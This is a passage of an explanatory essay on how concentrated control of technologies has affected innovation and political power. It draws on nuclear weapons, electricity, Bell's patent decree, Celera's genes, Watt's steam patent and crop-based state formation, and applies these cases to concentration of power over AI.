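# Who controls a new technology, how that shapes its effects, and what it means for AI

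## What counts as centralised, and what counts as transformative?

Some technologies stay under the control of a few states or firms for decades, while others spread until nearly everyone uses them. Economists and historians study this difference because it may affect how fast a technology changes a society and who benefits. The question now also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies build the most capable systems and some researchers fear that whoever controls such systems could come to dominate everyone else.

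Nuclear weapons and electricity are near opposite ends of the range. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that these states had 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, about 83 per cent of them American or Russian. The weapons suddenly and drastically changed war between great powers but left most of daily life as it was. In 2024, 92 per cent of the world's people had electricity, according to Tracking SDG 7's *Access to Electricity*, part of a yearly report from the World Bank and other agencies. Electricity changed factories, homes and communication over several generations.

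Two cases are too few to show that tight control makes a technology's effects narrow and sharp, while wide use makes them broad and slow. Testing that idea also requires clearer definitions of "centralised" and "transformative".

### Control and benefits

Centralisation of control is the degree to which few actors decide how to make a technology, who may use it and for what. Centralisation of benefits is the degree to which few actors receive the income or advantage that the technology creates. A technology can be centralised in one of these senses but not the other, although people often conflate them.

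Suppose one firm holds the only patent on a pump that saves a farmer 100 dollars a year and costs the firm 5 dollars a year to supply. Each pump creates a gain of 95 dollars a year, whatever the price. If the firm charges 10 dollars a year, it keeps 5 dollars of the gain and the farmer keeps 90. If it charges 90 dollars, it keeps 85 and the farmer keeps 10. Control is equally centralised in both cases, but the benefits are much more centralised at the higher price. Even so, a low price doesn't make up for the lack of shared control, because the firm can raise the price next year or stop selling.

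The opposite combination is also possible. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe an AI developer that makes its systems widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit because of the structure of the market.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found the same confusion in how AI companies talk about "democratising" their products. The word can mean spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits or its governance (the decisions about how people build, share and use it), and these aims sometimes conflict. If the public wants a dangerous system kept from general use, democratic governance requires less open access. The paper's example is a drug-discovery tool that a malicious user could use to find new toxins. A small, licensed group could run the tool while anyone in need received the medicines.

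### Four layers of control

Control of a technology has at least four layers: knowledge of how to make it; the materials, facilities and money needed to produce it; who has access to it; and what it is used for. An actor can dominate one layer and have little control over another.

Production seems to be the tightest layer for nuclear weapons. Analysts estimate the size of an arsenal partly from the amount of plutonium and highly enriched uranium a state has made. The last two layers can also be separate. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 bombs at airbases in allied European countries. Several allies provide aircraft to deliver them, but the US Air Force retains custody. These allies have a form of access without the power to decide on use.

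With electricity, by contrast, supply can be completely centralised while use is not. In many towns a single company runs the wires, but nearly every household has a connection and the company has no say over whether a customer runs a lamp or a lathe. Access also varies by degree. Tracking SDG 7 sorts household supply into six tiers by attributes such as capacity, reliability and affordability, and a small solar kit typically reaches only the lowest ones. Some households near the grid remain unconnected because they can't afford the connection fee and the wiring. Nobody has forbidden them to use electricity, so a low rate of use is poor evidence that someone is controlling it.

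Control over an AI model depends much on how its developer shares it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. If it keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its own servers, many people may have access, but the developer can still refuse certain uses. Attempts to restrict access can fail. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, but Seger and colleagues recount that someone leaked them within about a week. Google shared the knowledge layer of a technique for imitating artistic styles by publishing it, and tried to keep the access layer by withholding the code, but one person reproduced it in 11 days.

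### Four measures

The simplest measure of centralisation is the number of independent holders. Two firms that fix prices together act as one, so they don't count as independent. States can also become less independent of each other by coordinating. France and the United Kingdom agreed in July 2025 that their separate nuclear forces "can be coordinated". There are still nine nuclear-armed states, but these two are slightly less independent of each other than before.

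A second measure is the lead, the time between one actor gaining a capability and the next actor gaining it. The United States first tested a nuclear weapon in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, so the American lead was four years. A lead matters more when the technology is changing quickly, because the leader can use that time to pull further ahead.

The share of gains captured measures how centralised the benefits are. In the pump example, it is about 5 per cent at the low price (5 of 95) and 89 per cent at the high price (85 of 95). It is much harder to estimate in real markets, because nobody directly observes what a product is worth to each buyer.

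The fourth measure, the Herfindahl index, accounts for both the number of holders and their size. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) calculates it by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares.

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25 per cent each give 4 × 625 = 2,500, while four firms with 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 5,200. Both markets have four firms, but the second scores more than twice as high. A single firm gives the maximum of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same value, so the second market is about as concentrated as one with 1.9 equal firms. US competition authorities generally call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points,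 which includes even the market with four equal firms.

The same calculation can be applied to things other than sales, such as nuclear warheads. The nine stockpiles in Kristensen and Korda's estimates yield an index of about 3,540, equivalent to 2.8 equal holders. This describes the distribution of warheads fairly well, but it is a rather poor guide to who can deter whom. North Korea's roughly 60 warheads add less than half a point to the index, though few governments would treat them as negligible. The index also leaves out every state that has no warheads. Any such figure depends on what one chooses to count, and at which layer.

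### Transformative change

"Transformative" has at least two current meanings, which differ greatly in how much change they require. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk, reserves the term for AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. To show how demanding this standard is, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Neither nuclear weapons nor electricity would meet the standard on its own.

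Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, set a lower bar, which suits a comparison across many technologies better. The core of their account is irreversibility: a technology is transformative if it contributes to a change in some important domain of life that people cannot undo. They connect this with lock-in, where a technology has become so widely used that changing course is extremely difficult. They then describe transformative change along three dimensions:

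- Generality is how many aspects of life and society the change affects.
- Fundamentality is how far it reaches into the basic ways in which people live, work and organise.
- Extremity is how large the change is over a short period.

Nuclear weapons score low on generality but high on fundamentality and extremity, because they abruptly changed the calculations behind any war between great powers. Electricity scores very high on generality.

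In a later version of the paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone refer to *practical* irreversibility, which is sensible because hardly any social change is strictly irreversible. They also drop fundamentality and use breadth and extremity to define three levels. Narrowly transformative change is practically irreversible but confined mainly to one domain, as with nuclear weapons. Transformative change is broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, as with electricity. Radically transformative change is both broad and extreme enough to shift the long-run measures of human progress. This top level matches Open Philanthropy's usage.

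The simplification makes it harder to explain why some lasting changes are not transformative. One of the 2019 examples of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 patent. Typists are very unlikely to abandon it now, so its spread is broad and practically irreversible, but no one would say it transformed society. Fundamentality explained why, but without it the explanation depends on the word "important", and what is important remains a matter of judgement.

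It is also hard to tell when a change becomes irreversible. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. Irreversibility may also depend on more than the technology. Mass surveillance could permanently change a government's ability to suppress dissent, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that whether it does depends more on politics than on the equipment.

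### General purpose technologies

Economists call electricity a general purpose technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives three criteria for such technologies: people adopt them widely, they prompt abundant further inventions, and they keep improving. Its list of examples, adapted from the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, runs from the domestication of plants through writing, printing and the steam engine to the internet.

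They explain the economics by contrasting the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that turns mechanical energy into electric current. A light bulb helps people work better in the dark. Suppose that output per hour is growing at 2 per cent a year, and that bulbs raise its level by 5 per cent once every workplace has them. If they take ten years to spread, growth runs at about 2.5 per cent during that decade and then falls back to 2 per cent, leaving output permanently higher than it would otherwise have been.

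The dynamo differed from the light bulb because it led to a series of further innovations. Factories had used belts to carry power from a steam engine to their machines. Wires and electric motors wasted less energy, a gain like the light bulb's, but they also let owners rearrange the factory floor, which raised productivity again. Reliable current later made possible the electric arc furnace for scrap steel and the fabrication of computer chips. Economists call later inventions that build on an earlier one follow-on innovations. Each one started its own temporary rise in growth, and these rises overlapped.

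Baily and colleagues distinguish another class of inventions that make research itself more efficient, with the compound microscope as their model. They find that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has the characteristics of both classes. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) distinguishes the two less sharply and says that general purpose technologies often involve a new "method of invention".

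A technology can be transformative without acting quickly. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that general purpose technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and in a staggered way. He allows for an exception if AI came to replace human labour in most domains, in which case the closest precedents would be the Neolithic and industrial revolutions.

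This class of technology matters for the question of control because much of its effect comes from what other people invent with it. Electricity would have had little effect if only its first producers had experimented with it. A state, by contrast, can get nearly the full strategic value of a nuclear weapon by keeping it in a silo.

### Power, and its extreme concentration

Power is a wider idea than control over a technology, which is one possible source of it. The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that an actor within a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", on whatever basis. He conceded that this covers almost anything, so he distinguished power from authority, where people obey commands because they are commands. A monopolist who can dictate terms to customers has power in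 Weber's sense but no authority over them. The same is true of a large bank that forces its rivals into a cartel, unless its managers can also give those rivals orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. Weber thought the transition from power to authority was gradual, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery.

Stead and Hobbs start from Weber's definition and ask when a concentration of power becomes extreme. Their answer has three parts, and all of them must hold:

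1. **Acquisition.** AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, for example through sole access to the best models or to the chips that run them.
2. **Disempowerment.** The group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force or through control of what they know.
3. **Entrenchment.** The arrangement sustains itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

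Requiring all of these conditions excludes many cases. A company that earns enormous profits from AI meets only the first. A dictatorship that uses AI to crush its opponents may meet the first two but still fall to a rival state or a succession struggle. Stead and Hobbs have a global majority in mind, so even lasting tyranny in one country would probably fall short. Entrenchment is practical irreversibility applied to an arrangement of power, and it is the hardest condition to verify because a regime can look permanent until shortly before it collapses.

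### How centralisation might matter

Comparing nuclear weapons with electricity can't show what centralisation does, because the two differ in so many other ways. Nuclear weapons would have few peaceful uses no matter how many people owned them. A government may also take control of a technology because it expects the effects to be large, so the expected effects can lead to centralisation rather than result from it. Better evidence comes from cases where the same or a very similar technology was tightly controlled in one place or period and loosely controlled in another. In such cases, centralisation might alter four things.

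Who controls a technology can affect how quickly it develops. A sole owner may invest more because it can expect to recover the cost of development. But it may also hold back an improvement that threatens its existing business, or shut out people who would have found the next use.

A technology can spread slowly and still have a large effect. Restricting access to a general purpose technology probably reduces its total effect by cutting off follow-on innovation. But exclusive possession of a weapon may increase its effect, because a rival's matching weapon would cancel part of the advantage.

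Centralisation may also change what kind of effects a technology has. Whoever decides how it is used can favour military over civilian uses, or surveillance over communication, and can steer the gains towards owners, workers or customers. Two societies could adopt the same machine equally fast and end up with very different distributions of income and power.

The last is permanence, which centralisation could both reduce and increase. A sole holder could in principle withdraw a technology, which is impossible once thousands of people know how to make it. But a sole holder can also use the technology to secure its own position, which may outlast any advantage the technology first gave.

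## Does control by a few slow a technology down?

A sole owner has reasons both to improve its technology and to hold improvements back. Economists have good arguments for expecting either set of reasons to be stronger, so cases where someone suddenly opened or closed a technology are especially useful evidence.

### Why a monopolist might hold back, or push ahead

A monopolist that improves its product partly replaces profits it was already earning, while a newcomer has no such profits to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect and credit the idea to Kenneth Arrow.

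Suppose a lamp costs 60 dollars to make, and at a price of p dollars people buy (100 − p) thousand lamps a year. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging 80 dollars, at which it sells 20,000 lamps and earns 400,000 dollars a year. If a new method cut the cost to 40 dollars, the monopolist would charge 70 dollars, sell 30,000 lamps and earn 900,000 dollars a year. The method is therefore worth 500,000 dollars a year to the monopolist.

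Now suppose that many competing firms make the lamps, so the price is already 60 dollars, and an outside inventor patents the same method. The inventor can charge these firms a royalty of 20 dollars a lamp. The price stays at 60 dollars, sales stay at 40,000 lamps, and the inventor collects 800,000 dollars a year. If the research costs the equivalent of 600,000 dollars a year, the inventor will do it but the monopolist won't.

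The gap between the outsider's incentive and the monopolist's is proportionally smaller for radical inventions. If the method cut the cost to 10 dollars, it would be worth 2,025,000 dollars a year to the outsider and 1,625,000 to the monopolist. The outsider's incentive would then be 25 per cent larger, compared with 60 per cent in the previous example.

The example also assumes that nobody can enter the monopolist's market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), which reversed the result. If a rival patented the 40-dollar method, it could sell at just under 60 dollars and take every customer. The monopolist would then earn nothing instead of 900,000 dollars a year, so it would pay more for the patent than the 800,000 dollars a year that the rival could make from it. A monopolist may therefore pursue new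 technology more eagerly when rivals threaten its market than when its position is secure, although it may also buy patents just to keep them from others.

Joseph Schumpeter defended big firms with market power on other grounds in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). Research is expensive and often fails. A firm with thin margins can't easily pay for it, and imitators may soon copy whatever it finds. Monopoly profit both funds research and rewards it, and a large firm can run many projects at once so that no single failure ruins it.

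General purpose technologies, such as electricity, can also develop slowly because the companies that improve them and the companies that use them each get only part of the gain from their own innovations. Suppose a better motor would cost its maker 10 million dollars to develop, and would bring the maker 7 million and the factories that use it 8 million. The maker won't develop it, even though the total gain exceeds the cost. A factory owner may likewise decide not to redesign a workshop around the motor, because part of the gain would go to the motor maker through higher sales. Each also has less reason to invest while the other holds back. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*, conclude that if the two sides deal with each other only at arm's length, both will innovate "too little, too late". This is an argument against monopoly pricing,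 but it doesn't favour complete decentralisation either, because a single owner of the motor and the factories would count both gains. However, no company could own, or even foresee, all the uses of electricity.

### Opening Bell's patents

In the 1950s the American Telephone & Telegraph company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, ran nearly all long-distance telephone service in the United States. The government sued in 1949 to break up the company and settled in 1956 for a consent decree, a negotiated court order. The decree left Bell whole but confined it to telecommunications and made it license its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force.

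*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used the decree to measure how much these patents had held back follow-on innovation. It counted citations by other companies, because inventors still had to cite a Bell patent even when they could use it for free. It matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others of the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Both groups received citations at about the same rate until 1954. From 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 per cent more than the comparison implied they otherwise would have.

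Small, young firms and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32 per cent, and everyone else by about 6 per cent. Bell had previously charged royalties of only 1 to 6 per cent of the sale price, but it preferred to trade licences with firms that had patents to offer, and newcomers had few. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licensing agreements with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new, and their citations didn't rise. If Bell's fields had become more promising in 1955, these companies' citations should have risen too.

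Almost all the extra invention happened outside telecommunications. The decree gave other firms access to Bell's patents, but Bell still controlled the market for telephone equipment. Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A witness told Congress that permission to use a patent was rather useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product". However, 58 per cent of the patents were mainly useful in industries where Bell didn't compete, and a firm that learned from those could find buyers. Watzinger and colleagues also considered whether telephone technology had merely run out of ideas, which seems unlikely because Bell kept patenting telephone inventions at a healthy rate.

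Bell did not cut its research much in response, although it moved more of that work towards telephones. This is weaker evidence against Schumpeter than it may appear, because Bell kept most of its reasons to do research. It could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents, and regulators allowed it a return on its investment.

### Genes and German chemicals

The sequencing of the human genome allows a comparison between genes whose data one company controlled and genes whose data anyone could use. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its data in the public domain. Celera, a private company that began sequencing in 1999, used contracts to restrict the use of its data on the genes it sequenced first. Academics could use this data freely for research, but firms had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project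 sequenced it too, which it had done for all of them by 2003.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared the 1,682 Celera genes with others first sequenced in the same year. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, against 5.4 per cent of the rest. Celera's genes might already have been less promising, so Williams also checked whether research on the same gene increased once the protection ended, and whether Celera genes that were protected for longer fared worse. Across these comparisons, protection reduced later research and products by about 20 to 30 per cent. The protection lasted at most two years and had a known end date, yet its effect was still visible in 2009.

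Even so, the world might not have been better off without Celera. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved its target up to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If competition caused the change, as many observers think, the prospect of private control sped up the sequencing, even though the control itself slowed down the work that followed.

The First World War produced a much larger transfer of knowledge between countries. The US government confiscated German-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act and from 1919 licensed many of them to American firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) studied 7,248 narrow fields of organic chemistry, 336 of which contained at least one licensed patent. Patenting by American inventors later rose by about 20 per cent in those fields relative to the others. Patenting by French inventors, who couldn't obtain the licences,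 showed no such increase.

The largest effects came six to nine years after most of the licensing. Firms evidently needed much more than the text of a patent to use it. In a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed. American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, because its German owner had left critical details out of the patent. Licences held by the chemical company Du Pont raised its patenting about four times as much as licences held by others. Firms probably learned a good deal by making the products.

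American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have chosen fields with good prospects. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis using all the patents that firms could have licensed, and the estimate fell only slightly. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the American licensing was also associated with 28 per cent more invention in Germany in the affected fields.

In all these cases, however, the owners lost rights only once, and only over things they had already invented. An inventor who expected to lose every future patent might behave differently.

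### Did James Watt hold back steam?

The best-known accusation that a single patent slowed a technology concerns James Watt's steam engine. Watt's main improvement was a separate condenser, which cooled the used steam outside the cylinder so the cylinder could stay hot. He patented it in 1769, and Parliament later extended the patent to 1800. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton typically charged mines a third of what the mines saved on coal compared with the older Newcomen engine.

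Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) that James Watt's steam engine patent delayed the industrial revolution. By their figures, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent was in force and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades afterwards. They say fuel efficiency hardly changed under the patent, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. They add that patents hampered Watt too, because someone else had patented the use of a crank and he had to devise an awkward gear instead.

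These before-and-after comparisons have no comparison group of similar engines outside the patent. Demand for power was growing anyway, and engineers were getting better at boring cylinders and building boilers. Buyers could also get engines from other suppliers. John Kanefsky and John Robey (1980), in *Steam Engines in 18th-Century Britain*, counted roughly 2,200 engines built in that century, of which Boulton and Watt supplied fewer than 500.

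George Selgin and John Turner dispute the charge against Watt's patent in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011). The important advance after Watt was high-pressure steam, which can drive an engine without a condenser. They argue that Watt's condenser patent therefore couldn't block it in the way critics suppose, and they attribute the delay to other causes, including fear of explosions. They even think the patent may have helped, because Richard Trevithick took up high-pressure steam partly to avoid paying for Watt's condenser. Watt's early difficulties also support Schumpeter's side. His first commercial engines started work only in 1776, seven years into a patent that was originally due to last fourteen. Boulton might not have invested as much without the extension.

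The best evidence for openness comes from Cornwall, whose copper and tin mines had to bring in their coal by sea. Alessandro Nuvolari (2004) describes what happened there in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*. When Watt's patent expired, Boulton and Watt's engineers left, and the mines' steam engines got worse for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers began a monthly report, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which gave details of each engine and the work it did per bushel of coal. Engineers could see which designs did best and copy them, and few took out patents. Average efficiency roughly tripled by the early 1840s.

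Cornish mine owners had unusually strong reasons to save coal, and many held shares in several mines, so they gained when a neighbour's engine improved. Manufacturers in Lancashire, where coal was cheap, were slow to adopt the Cornish design. Cornwall shows that engineers could make rapid progress without exclusive rights, but not that steam engines everywhere would have improved as fast without Watt's patent. Even in Cornwall, little improved after the patent ended until someone organised the sharing of results.

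### When rulers block a technology

A ruler can hold back a technology that would make the whole country richer, including the ruler. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) argue that new technologies can create new centres of wealth and organisation, which make a ruler easier to replace. They call this the political replacement effect. In principle, the people who gain from the technology could pay the ruler to step aside. But nothing would force them to keep paying once the ruler had lost power, so the ruler can't rely on their promise.

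A simplified version of the model covers a single period. Let a ruler's income be R, and let a new technology raise it by a proportion g. The ruler stays in power with probability *b* after blocking the technology and *a* after adopting it. A ruler who cares only about expected income adopts if

a × (1 + g) > b.

With an income of 100 and a technology that raises it by 20 per cent, some invented probabilities show how the choice can change:

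| Ruler's position | Survival if blocking | Survival if adopting | Expected income if blocking | Expected income if adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 99% | 97% | 99 | 116 |
| Established but vulnerable | 90% | 60% | 90 | 72 |
| Facing strong rivals | 45% | 50% | 45 | 60 |

In the model, a secure ruler adopts a new technology because it is hardly a threat. A ruler with strong rivals adopts it because refusing would only help them. A ruler between these extremes blocks it for fear of losing power. The model therefore doesn't predict that more concentrated power always means slower progress. Foreign danger can also change the decision, because a ruler whose country is backward may lose a war and be removed from power.

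Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical examples are the Russian and Habsburg empires, whose rulers feared that railways and factories would spread unrest. Egor Kankrin, finance minister to Tsar Nicholas I, opposed railways partly because he distrusted a more mobile population. In 1850 Russia had about 500 kilometres of track and Britain nearly 10,000. Russia built railways much faster after its defeat in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, as their model would predict. The Habsburg emperor Francis I reportedly refused a railway because he feared it would bring revolution into the country.

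Railways are only a moderately good test, though. Russia was poorer than Britain, with less industry and much longer distances, so it would have built railways later under almost any government. Nicholas overruled Kankrin and in 1842 ordered a line from St Petersburg to Moscow. The Austrian government approved a major steam railway in 1836, the year after Francis died. The rulers' fears are well documented, but it is much less certain how many years of delay they caused.

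### Catching up and moving the frontier

Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that centralised systems are good at exploiting existing technology but bad at finding what comes next. When the task is to copy a known method, planners can set targets and compare each factory's results with a benchmark. At the frontier, nobody knows what a good result looks like, and much of the useful knowledge is scattered among people the planners never meet.

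The Soviet Union grew quickly while building heavy industry but failed at computing, even though it built a rival to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow. Officials in Moscow directed the work there, while engineers in California could leave one firm and try the same idea at another. Japan's closely linked companies made its car workers 17 per cent more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. Those companies did poorly once competitive advantage came to depend on software. In the United States, antitrust action had pushed IBM to sell software separately from hardware and broken up AT&T, which left more room for start-ups.

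Frey's pattern is plausible, but countries differ in too many ways for it to count as a measured effect. Japan, for example, also had a financial crash in the 1990s. And the Soviet Union did succeed at the frontier when it put the first satellite and the first person into space. A central authority may do well at the frontier when it can state the goal in advance and is willing to spend almost anything to reach it.

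Frey's evidence from AI is out of date. He cited language models' score of about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of reasoning, as a sign that a few companies could not achieve real breakthroughs by making models larger. A handful of very large developers soon built models that scored far above that, on both the original test and a harder version. These developers were competing fiercely, however, so their progress is not evidence that a monopoly would have done the same.

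Bell Labs, the research arm of the Bell System, is a more awkward case for Frey because its work was so open-ended. In 1950 it employed 6,000 people, about a third of them scientists and engineers. A start-up could hardly have supported research on this scale. Bell paid for basic science without knowing which parts would be useful, and it could wait for results because its income from telephones was secure. In 1947 the laboratory invented the transistor, the small electronic switch on which modern computers depend, and in 1954 it invented the solar cell.

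But Bell misjudged what to do with some of its inventions. An official investigation in the 1930s found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them. One of its engineers had a working telephone answering machine by 1934, but managers shelved it, which is close to a pure case of the replacement effect. The historian Mark Clark found in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993) that they feared people would use the telephone less if machines could record their calls.

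Bell shared the transistor widely, largely because of the antitrust suit. Its managers didn't want to draw attention to their market power, so in 1952 they offered to license the patents to any firm that paid 25,000 dollars in advance royalties. They also ran a nine-day course on how to make transistors. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, took the course. Some of Bell's engineers liked the licensing plan because they hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. Sony bought a licence and by 1957 was selling a pocket radio.

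Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, estimate that the licensing and training raised citations to the transistor patents by about 135 per cent. Many of the extra citations came from other fields of technology, which was not true of Bell's ordinary patents after 1956. Citations didn't rise further when the decree cut the royalty to zero, so access and instruction seem to have mattered more than the price. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because the estimate rests on 72 patents and nothing else from the period was much like a transistor. Watzinger and colleagues used a wider set of patents in earlier work and estimated an increase of 52 per cent. Nagler and colleagues also can't tell whether the licensing led to inventions that would otherwise never have existed or only made inventions happen sooner.

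### Which control slowed which progress

Control most clearly slowed follow-on innovation by others when owners could refuse or restrict the use of something they had already invented. At Bell, this hurt small newcomers most. The effect was usually moderate. Watzinger and colleagues compared their 17 per cent figure with other studies of biotechnology and chemistry, which found gains of about 10 to 20 per cent when patent restrictions ended. A study of patents that courts had struck down found a 50 per cent gain, perhaps because people only go to court over valuable patents. A study of patents on human genes found no effect, so even in genetics the result depends on the form of protection.

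Control over customers could cancel the benefit of open knowledge, as it did with telephones. Rulers' control probably delayed technologies that threatened their position, but nobody has a good estimate of by how much.

There is little sign that concentrating money and talent slowed the original inventions, and at Bell Labs it probably helped. The transistor had wide effects because one rich organisation invented it and then, under legal pressure, let many others use it. It remains unclear how often an organisation would pay for such research if it knew from the start that it would have to share the results.

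## When has a technology changed who rules?

The Russian and Austrian officials who distrusted railways feared that the technology could weaken their rulers. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the novelist George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

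Orwell credited the musket with the success of the American and French revolutions, because people could make it almost anywhere. Rifles were harder to make but easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Ethiopians could fight for their independence. After that, he thought, every advance in weapons had favoured the state over the individual. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. He expected the atomic bomb to leave two or three super-states that would never use it on each other and that no subject people could resist.

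The nuclear powers have indeed avoided all-out war with one another. But most European colonies became independent within three decades of the essay, even though Britain and France acquired the bomb during that time.

Orwell admitted that his rule would have exceptions. A more basic problem is that politics may determine which weapon a country uses. Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson argue in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (2015) that although the longbow was cheaper and better than the crossbow, French and Scottish kings kept to the crossbow because the longbow worked only if a ruler trained large numbers of commoners, who might then join a rebellion. They argue that England used the longbow because it was politically stable enough for its kings to take that risk.

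### Crops a ruler can tax

This kind of reverse causation is easier to rule out in farming, because soil and climate limit what people can grow, regardless of what their rulers want.

The traditional explanation of the first states is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and this surplus fed kings, officials and soldiers. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, propose instead that states arose where food was easy to take. Cereals ripen in a short season, so farmers have to store the grain, and a tax collector can seize it from the granary. Grain also keeps well and is worth transporting. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest.

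They also doubt that better farming would have left a surplus to tax, because in early societies more food usually led to more people. In their view, taxation could create the surplus. If a ruler seizes part of the grain, the population shrinks. Each remaining farmer then produces more, until the farmers can feed both themselves and the ruler.

Mayshar and colleagues' main data come from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, which describes more than 1,200 societies, most as observers found them in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It ranks political organisation on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Comparing cereal growers with everyone else wouldn't show whether cereals or states came first, since a state might make its subjects grow grain. They therefore estimated, from the local climate alone, how many more calories per hectare cereals could yield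 than roots or tubers. They then used only the variation in crop choice that this advantage explained, a method called instrumental variables.

Where the advantage was one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between societies), societies were about 20 percentage points more likely to rely on cereals and stood about a quarter of a level higher. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimated effect of growing cereals of a little over one level, similar to the step from a large chiefdom to a state. Fertile land had no clear effect once the analysis accounted for crop type.

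Climate could still affect politics in other ways, such as through disease. A further test used the exchange of crops that followed Columbus's voyages, because it changed which crops did best in each country without changing the climate. Before 1500, maize was the only major cereal in the Americas, and Europe, Asia and Africa had no potatoes, sweet potatoes or cassava. Across 151 countries between 1000 and 1950, a one-standard-deviation increase in the cereal advantage raised a country's government score by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before 1500, the countries that later gained most had not been following a different trend from the others. European conquest coincided with the exchange, but leaving out periods of colonial rule reduced the effect by only about a third.

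The result from the *Ethnographic Atlas* weakens under some changes in method. Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, reproduced the main table and then tested variations. When they capped the highest 3 per cent of values for the cereal advantage, one central estimate fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. In one version with added controls for climate, hierarchy was associated with fertile land but not with cereals. They did not retest the evidence from the exchange of crops.

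Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, instead placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages and inferred the order in which each had acquired grain, taxes and a state. Grain probably came before states and predicted later taxation, whereas intensive agriculture was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. Their method also depends on strong assumptions, but the results support the same sequence. The size of the effect is much less certain.

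### Who controls the water

A crop that rulers can tax may help a state to form, but it doesn't determine how much power the ruler has over the farmers. Karl Wittfogel argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that large irrigation works needed central direction, and that whoever directed them became a despot. Archaeologists have since shown that states often existed centuries before large-scale irrigation. *Irrigation and Autocracy* (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2017) tested the narrower claim that countries whose farming depended on irrigation are less democratic today.

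Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender tested whether countries that depend on irrigation are less democratic. They used geography and climate to estimate how much irrigation would help each country, rather than measuring how much land it actually irrigates, because a strong autocrat may be better able to build canals. In a 2012 version of the paper, they measured this as the share of farmland on which irrigation would more than double the yield, which is 1 for Egypt and 0 for Denmark. The published study found that irrigation-dependent countries were about six points less democratic on a 21-point scale.

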